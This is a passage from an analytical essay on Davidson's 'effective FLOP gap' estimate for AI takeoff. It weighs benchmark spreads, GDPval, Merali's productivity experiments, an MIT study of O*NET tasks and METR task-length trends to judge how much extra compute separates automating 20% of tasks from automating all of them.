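Davidson used the spread between benchmarks as evidence about the economy, although that spread depends on who collected the benchmarks and why. His effective FLOP gap is the increase in effective training compute from AI that can readily do 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that can do all of them, and nobody has data on how much compute each of those tasks requires. Finnveden's extrapolations were the closest substitute available in 2023, because they estimated how much compute a model would need to score 90% on each of a varied set of tests.

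### Davidson's estimate

Davidson read the distance between the first and last crossings of 90% off Finnveden's charts and then adjusted it.

| Step | Estimate after the step |
|---|---|
| First to last crossing of 90%, with straight lines or sigmoids | 4 or 5 OOMs |
| Leave out text completion, which closely resembles GPT-3's own training | 4 OOMs |
| Allow for Chinchilla scaling, which reaches a given loss with less compute | 3 OOMs |
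| Allow for economic tasks being more varied than benchmarks | 5 OOMs |

In the last step, Davidson tentatively added 2 OOMs without calculating the figure. He expected economic tasks to vary more because nobody selected them to suit language models and many of them aren't about language. At half an OOM a year, the rate he used for growth without help from AI, 2 OOMs would take four years.

He also compared two models of similar size that were trained differently. AlphaStar, which learned to play the video game StarCraft by reinforcement learning, has 139 million parameters and took about 2 × 10²³ FLOP to train. GPT-1, a language model, took about 10¹⁹ FLOP. If some valuable tasks needed AlphaStar's kind of training and others needed only GPT-1's, their thresholds could be more than 4 OOMs apart.

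This comparison is out of date. Developers of reasoning models start from a pretrained language model and add reinforcement learning, and even when the two stages use equal compute, the total only doubles (0.3 orders of magnitude). Tasks without checkable answers might still need far more compute, but nobody has measured how much.

Davidson concluded from all the comparisons between domains that the gap was above 3 orders of magnitude, with 5 as his best guess and 8 plausible. His overall best guess is lower, at 4, partly because comparisons with animal brains and human intelligence suggested smaller gaps.

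### Progress within one domain

Davidson also estimated how fast scores rise within a single domain. From a quick look at published results, he judged that 2 OOMs more compute raises scores on large collections such as BIG-Bench and MMLU by about 10 to 40%. If these figures are percentage points of normalised score and the curve is logistic, they can be converted to widths with the width formula.

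| Rise over 2 OOMs | Width if the rise starts at 10% | Width if the rise is centred on 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 10.8 OOMs | 21.9 OOMs |
| 40 points | 4.0 OOMs | 5.2 OOMs |

The upper figure of 40 points fits fairly well with the measured widths of 2.7 to 3.5 OOMs for BIG-Bench Hard and about 5.6 for MMLU-Pro. A rise of only 10 points fits a curve like MMLU-Pro's near its ends, for example from 3% to 13%. We can't infer much about width from the range of 10 to 40 points without knowing where on the curve the models were.

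A reviewer of Davidson's report objected to this whole line of evidence in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, arguing that AI has already crossed the full human range in some domains and hasn't started in others, so progress within one domain can't show how far apart the domains are. In Go, for example, Davidson estimated that going from an intermediate amateur to the world's best player takes about 1 to 3 orders of magnitude more training compute. But only the very best players can earn a living from Go, so most of that range has no economic value, and it doesn't cover any other kind of work.

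The objection is right about Go but only partly right about BIG-Bench and MMLU. Scores on those two benchmarks are averages over many tasks, so part of each benchmark's width comes from the spread between its tasks. The width can therefore put a limit on that spread, as long as it's clear which tasks the benchmark covers.

### Benchmarks are selected for difficulty

A set of benchmarks could show how much economic tasks vary only if it included very easy and very hard tasks in realistic proportions. Benchmark authors avoid both extremes, as OpenAI did when it chose the tests for the GPT-3 paper.

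Suppose authors only publish tests whose thresholds are within 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs) of the best current model's training compute, in either direction. Then the observed thresholds can't span more than 4 OOMs, even if the thresholds for real tasks span 10. Finnveden's 4 to 5 OOMs could mostly result from which tests authors choose to publish.

In the discussion under Finnveden's 2020 post, a researcher in natural language processing wrote that benchmarks become popular when models are easy to apply to them, simple methods give a reasonable starting score, and further gains look achievable. SuperGLUE, for example, was built from tasks on which people still did much better than the models of the time. Every task also had to be a simple choice between a few answers, which excludes most of what people do at work.

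Davidson adds 2 OOMs to correct for this selection. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* instead proposes treating the spread between benchmarks as only a lower bound. A forecaster with several lower bounds should use roughly the largest one, not their average, because averaging a strong bound with weak ones loses information.

This advice is sensible, but the benchmark figure isn't a strict lower bound, because Davidson measured the distance between 90% crossings, which also includes differences in width. In the Apple experiment, the 90% crossings of eight benchmarks spanned 8.2 OOMs, while their midpoints spanned only 5.1. Selection makes the measured spread too small and using 90% crossings can make it too large, and there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

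Collecting benchmarks from many years, as Ho and colleagues did, avoids the limit of 4 OOMs. But if people keep writing benchmarks for the models of their time, the spread of such a collection mostly shows how far models advanced over those years.

### From a range to a share of the economy

Davidson compared the effective FLOP gap with the distance between the first and last benchmark. That distance is a full range, whereas the gap starts at the 20th percentile of tasks, weighted by value. If thresholds follow a normal distribution, the expected range of 20 randomly chosen tasks is 3.7 standard deviations and the distance from the 20th to the 99th percentile is 3.2, so the range overstates the gap by about a sixth.

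The gap depends more on how much of the upper tail counts as "all tasks". The table converts two benchmark ranges, 3 OOMs (before Davidson's last adjustment) and 5 OOMs (after it), into gaps that start at 20% of tasks.

| End of the gap | Standard deviations | Gap if 20 benchmarks span 3 OOMs | Gap if 20 benchmarks span 5 OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of tasks | 2.1 | 1.7 OOMs | 2.8 OOMs |
| 99% of tasks | 3.2 | 2.5 OOMs | 4.2 OOMs |
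| 99.9% of tasks | 3.9 | 3.2 OOMs | 5.3 OOMs |

If task difficulty followed a normal distribution, which has no maximum, the gap to 100% of tasks would be infinite. In practice the economy has a hardest task, but a small sample of benchmarks is unlikely to include anything like it. If 1% of work by value is far harder for AI than the rest, 20 randomly chosen tasks would include none of it 82% of the time. Even a group worth 5% would be missing from 36% of such samples. The hardest few per cent of tasks determine where the gap ends, but a small sample of benchmarks provides almost no evidence about them.

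A range of benchmark thresholds also gives each benchmark equal weight, but a task that accounts for 5% of wages should count 50 times as much as one that accounts for 0.1%. The easiest and hardest benchmarks might correspond to very little paid work or to a great deal of it.

The same arithmetic gives rough upper limits on the spread between tasks within a domain. If every task in a benchmark jumped instantly from failure to success, all of the width of the average would come from the spread between tasks. With normally distributed thresholds, the distance from the 20th to the 99th percentile would then be 1.24 times that width, or about 3.3 to 4.3 OOMs for BIG-Bench Hard and 6.9 for MMLU-Pro. Real tasks have some width of their own, so the true distances are smaller. These limits apply only to exam questions and puzzles, and the economy includes many other kinds of task.

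### Jobs that share the same bottleneck

Davidson also gave a reason the gap might be smaller than the spread between tasks. A task such as giving a presentation consists of many subtasks, and automating only a few may not justify reorganising the work. An AI that can write slides only from a carefully formatted plan doesn't help much if someone has to write that plan first.

He illustrated this with an invented economy of 100 subtasks, in which each larger task requires 90 of them. AI learns the subtasks one at a time, in random order. Of the larger tasks, 90% require the last subtask it learns, and about 99% require at least one of the last two. Nearly all the larger tasks therefore become fully automatable at almost the same moment, even if the subtasks are spread over many OOMs.

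In Davidson's example, automating even part of a larger task becomes practical only when AI can do 80 of its 90 subtasks. Real tasks overlap less than in the example, and organisations that have years to adapt will find more ways to use AI for part of a task. But the example shows that the size of the gap depends on what counts as one task. A typical benchmark question resembles a small subtask, and the spread between such questions needn't be the same as the spread between whole pieces of work.

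### Thresholds that move

In the experiments on model families and published models, a task's place on the scale of effective compute depended on the training data, most clearly for mathematics, although we have so far treated that place as fixed.

Developers can change several of the factors that, according to Davidson, make some tasks easier for AI than others. Some tasks have more recorded examples to learn from, some have answers that are easier to check than to produce, and for some, developers have built specialised training methods. In his summary, published by Open Philanthropy, Davidson lists as a limitation that his model treats algorithms and compute as inputs to AI development but leaves out data and training environments.

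Targeted training can widen or narrow the gap between tasks. Suppose two tasks have thresholds of 10²⁶ and 10²⁹ FLOP, and special training data can lower either by 2 OOMs. Collecting data for the easier task widens the gap from 3 OOMs to 5, while collecting it for the harder task narrows the gap to 1. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers probably widened the gap at first, because mathematics and programming were already among the tasks language models did best. Once those tasks are largely solved, developers have more reason to work on the others.

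The size of a compute gap can also depend on the base year, meaning the year whose algorithms are used to measure compute. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* compares transformers, the usual architecture of language models, with LSTMs, an older one, using scaling laws from Droppo and Elibol (2021). Loss scales as compute to the power −0.197 for transformers and −0.167 for LSTMs, so the advantage of transformers grows with scale. By these formulas, an LSTM would need about 10 times as much compute to match a transformer trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, and about 1,400 times as much to match one trained with 10³⁶ FLOP. A gap of 4 orders of magnitude for transformers would be 4.7 for LSTMs.

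### What score is good enough for work

The discussion under Finnveden's post was mainly about whether 90% on a benchmark means a model is useful. The language researcher doubted it for three reasons. Many jobs require someone to explain and answer for decisions, which a test of right answers doesn't measure. Software that relies on a model's output can fail badly when one answer is wrong, so the required accuracy may be close to 99.99%. And the benchmark labels are unreliable, so matching human scores on SuperGLUE may only show that people disagree about the answers.

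Finnveden replied that an error rate of 0.1 to 1% would be acceptable for many purposes. At such a rate, someone who orders something cheap every day would get the wrong item about once a year, and people already use translation and spelling software that is less reliable than that. He also expected 90% accuracy on most of these benchmarks to correspond to at least 99% in ordinary use, because benchmark authors had selected difficult and ambiguous questions.

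The researcher disagreed with this too, because models had scored well on MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and then failed on easy examples within minutes of someone trying them out. Finnveden thought this mattered less for GPT-3, which is given only a few examples of each test and so has less opportunity to learn tricks that work on one benchmark. But he agreed that GPT-3 with a million times more compute could not take over jobs such as journalism or management.

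Even if all tasks had the same midpoint, differences in how reliable a model must be would add to the spread. On a logistic curve, the additional compute needed to go beyond a score of 90% is as follows.

| Required success rate | Task 2.2 OOMs wide (k = 2) | Task 4.4 OOMs wide (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1.2 OOMs | 2.4 OOMs |
| 99.9% | 2.4 OOMs | 4.7 OOMs |
| 99.99% | 3.5 OOMs | 7.0 OOMs |

If one job needs 90% and another needs 99.99%, their thresholds are 3.5 OOMs apart on the narrower curve. That is more than the whole benchmark spread, which was 3 OOMs before Davidson's last adjustment. No experiment has tested whether scores follow the logistic curve this close to the top, so these figures illustrate how much reliability could matter but aren't forecasts.

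### GDPval and the cost of checking

The required score can also be much lower than 90%, if checking an answer takes less time than producing it. OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) provides data on this from 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. It covers nine sectors that each contribute over 5% of US output, with about five mainly digital, high-earning occupations in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied 1,320 tasks based on their own work, often with files to read and a document, spreadsheet or presentation to produce.

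For a subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a human professional's without being told which was which. The tasks took a professional 404 minutes on average. The experts judged 47.6% of the deliverables from the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, to be as good as or better than the professional's. Among OpenAI's own models, the win rate rose from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5.

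Patwardhan and colleagues also calculated how much time a professional would save by trying the model once, checking the result and redoing the task if it wasn't good enough. Checking took 109 minutes on average. Ignoring the model's own working time, this saves time only if

probability of success > checking time ÷ working time = 109 ÷ 404 ≈ 27%

GPT-4o was below that level and would have slowed the work to 0.87 times its normal speed. GPT-5 was above it and would have sped the work up to 1.12 times its normal speed, although it produced its output about 90 times as fast as a professional.

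The minimum useful score therefore varies with the task. If a task takes ten hours and checking the result takes half an hour, a model that succeeds 5% of the time is worth trying. If the task takes one hour and the checking time is the same, the model has to succeed half the time. On a curve with k = 1, these two success rates are 2.9 OOMs apart. Both are thresholds for helping a professional, and full automation needs a much higher one.

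The calculation also ignores the damage from errors that the checker misses. When other experts reviewed GPT-5's losing deliverables, they rated about 29% of them as bad or catastrophic. About 3% of the losing deliverables were catastrophic, with errors such as a wrong diagnosis or an insult to a customer, which is roughly one catastrophic result in every 55 tasks when the tasks GPT-5 did not lose are also counted.

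GPT-5 came out 15 months after GPT-4o. At the growth rates used earlier for ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath, 1.2 to 1.5 OOMs of effective compute a year, that is 1.5 to 1.9 OOMs. The rise from GPT-4o's 12.5% to GPT-5's 39.0% then implies a width of about 4.4 to 5.5 OOMs for GDPval as a whole. If this width came entirely from differences between tasks, the 20th and 99th percentile tasks would be about 5 to 7 OOMs apart. Both ranges are rough because GPT-5 also gained from reasoning, which general trends in effective compute may not fully capture.

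A win rate of 90% would also mean something different from 90% on an exam, because two equally good professionals would each win about half of their comparisons. Parity is therefore at about 50%, which is only 2.0 to 2.4 OOMs from GPT-4o's score on the same curve. Experts who graded the same work agreed with each other 71% of the time, so even a much better model might never reach 90%.

GDPval also gives some direct evidence that difficulty varies across tasks. In some occupations several models were close to parity, while in others every model had a low win rate. Win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. The order of difficulty depended partly on the developer, since GPT-5 did best on plain-text deliverables and Claude on every other file type.

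GDPval probably leaves out the hardest work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded tasks that require extensive unwritten knowledge, private data, specialised company software or communication with other people. They also put all the necessary context in the prompt. GPT-5 did worse when they cut the prompts to 42% of their original length and left it to work out the rest. GDPval matches office work much better than SuperGLUE does, but it too is limited to tasks that can be written down and graded.

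### Training compute and productivity

Ali Merali's experiments are the most direct test of how much additional training compute helps people at work, because he randomly assigned professionals to models trained with different amounts of compute. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or without any. Each tenfold increase in the model's training compute made them 12.3% faster and raised their grades by 0.18 standard deviations. At that rate, doubling their speed would take about six tenfold increases.

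*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025) found a smaller effect in the later experiment, which involved over 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Ten times the compute reduced working time by about 6%, and the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect (p ≈ 0.31). At that rate, halving the time would take about 11 orders of magnitude more compute. In both experiments the benefit rose gradually, with nothing resembling a threshold, so a forecaster would have to choose where to set one.

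The choice of threshold can change the answer by several OOMs. In the later experiment, experts graded work from 0 to 7, with a 2 required for payment and a 5 for a bonus. When models worked alone on analytical tasks, their grades rose by 0.51 points per OOM. At that rate, going from a 2 to a 5 takes 5.9 OOMs, and going from the average unassisted professional's grade of 3.52 to a 5 takes 2.9. The stronger models also tended to be newer, so both distances would probably be longer with fixed algorithms.

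The gains disappeared when people edited the model's output. The edited work scored about 4.35 whether the model was weak or strong, because people improved weak models' drafts but worsened those of the strongest models. A model's score on its own can therefore pass a threshold without any change in the quality of the finished work.

Merali also separated analytical tasks from those that required several steps with outside tools, such as making a chart in a spreadsheet and emailing it. Each year of model progress reduced the time for analytical tasks by 10.7% and for tasks with tools by 4.8%, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. Participants used an ordinary chat window with limited access to tools, so the second estimate reflects the experiment's software more than what newer models can do.

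### Thousands of tasks from the US labour market

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), an MIT FutureTech study with the same lead author as the regression on MMLU-Pro, covers far more kinds of work. Its tasks come from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of what people do in each occupation. The researchers used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 tasks, out of 18,786, on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%. They then had GPT-5 write realistic examples and collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025.

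People with experience in the occupation rated each answer from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager would accept it without edits. The results cover 6,648 tasks and about 61,000 ratings. 60% of answers were acceptable without edits, 49.7% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

The title describes two ways in which automation could advance. In a crashing wave, models go from almost always failing to almost always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, then move on to the next group. In a rising tide, they improve on nearly all tasks at once. In the terms used here, a crashing wave means that each task's width is small compared with the spread between tasks, and a rising tide means that the width is large. (Moravec's rising tide, which Davidson borrowed, is a different image, in which the water covers one piece of land after another.)

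Mertens and colleagues found that models improved gradually across a broad range of tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, the best models' success rate rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025, a gain of about 0.35 in log-odds a year. Dividing the difference in log-odds between two tasks by this rate converts it into years of progress, and multiplying those years by 1.2 to 1.5 converts them into orders of magnitude of compute.

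| Comparison | Success rates | Years of progress | OOMs of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal work and installation, maintenance and repair | 49.8% and 69.0% | 2.3 | 2.7 to 3.4 |
| Very long and very short tasks (99th and 1st percentiles) | 44.0% and 67.0% | 2.7 | 3.2 to 4.0 |
| The same task at 10% and at 90% | 10% and 90% | 12.4 | 15 to 19 |

Legal work had the lowest success rate of the 22 job families and installation, maintenance and repair the highest (counting only the parts of each job that a language model could help with). The gap between them is about 3 OOMs, similar to Davidson's benchmark spread before his last adjustment. Averages for whole job families hide differences between the tasks within them, so individual tasks must be further apart. But some of the difference is probably noise in the smaller families.

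The width in the last row is much larger than for any benchmark average in the earlier comparisons, and I would not attribute it to the models alone. Raters disagree, and some reject good work. If they accepted no more than 85% of perfect answers, the same data would imply a width of 10 to 12 OOMs. The estimate also assumes that a curve measured between about 60% and 70% keeps its shape from 10% to 90%.

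If widths are this large, a task's threshold depends more on the success rate required than on the kind of task. On a curve 15 OOMs wide, raising the required success rate from 70% to 90% raises the threshold by 4.6 OOMs, which is more than the difference between the thresholds for legal work and repairs.

The study also casts doubt on using one scale of effective compute for all tasks. Newer models outperformed older ones by a similar amount on short and long tasks, but models with over 100 billion parameters outperformed smaller ones mainly on short tasks. The distance in effective compute between a short and a long task would then depend on whether a developer gained that compute from a larger model or from newer methods.

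All the examples were self-contained, and the models answered in at most 700 words. No example required opening a file, using a program or talking to a colleague over several days. These limits and GPT-4's initial selection exclude many of the tasks that would mark the upper end of the effective FLOP gap.

### Task length as a measure of difficulty

METR ranks tasks by how long they take a person and finds the length at which a model succeeds half the time. Success falls much faster with length on METR's research and software tasks than in the MIT study by Mertens and colleagues. They report that when tasks are ten times as long, the log-odds of success fall by 1.08 in METR's data and 0.27 in their own. METR's very short tasks explain little of the difference, since the drop is still 0.99 without them. Errors in the reported task lengths would have to be implausibly large to explain it, typically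 a factor of 5.5. They think the more likely reason is that software tasks have definite right answers, while much office work doesn't.

At METR's slope, the success rate falls from 90% to 10% over about 4.1 tenfold increases in task length (4.39 ÷ 1.08), or 13.5 doublings. If the task length that models can manage doubles every four months and the slope stays the same, the success rate on a task of fixed length rises from 10% to 90% in about 4.5 years, or 5.4 to 6.8 OOMs of effective compute. The slope comes from all of METR's results together, and the curve for a single model may well be steeper, in which case the rise would take less time and compute.

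Under the same assumptions, a tenfold difference in task length is 3.3 doublings, which take 13 months and correspond to 1.3 to 1.7 OOMs. The doubling time in the MIT study was 2.7 months, so a tenfold difference corresponds to 0.9 to 1.1 OOMs. Mertens and colleagues warn that doubling times look very short when success hardly depends on task length, and they prefer to measure progress by success rates.

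Davidson considered a related argument but gave it half as much weight as the comparisons between domains. If training compute grows in proportion to how long a model has to think for each training example, a task that takes a month needs about 5 OOMs more training compute than one that takes 10 seconds. That is one OOM for each tenfold increase in task length, close to what the two trends suggest. The agreement may be a coincidence, because the time a task takes a person isn't the same as the time a model needs to learn from one example.

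In the MIT data, 80% of the tasks took between half an hour and 25 hours. If each tenfold increase in task length requires 0.9 to 1.7 OOMs more training compute, the longest of these tasks require about 1.5 to 2.8 OOMs more than the shortest. Projects that last months or years would require even more, but neither data set has enough of them to show whether the same rate continues.
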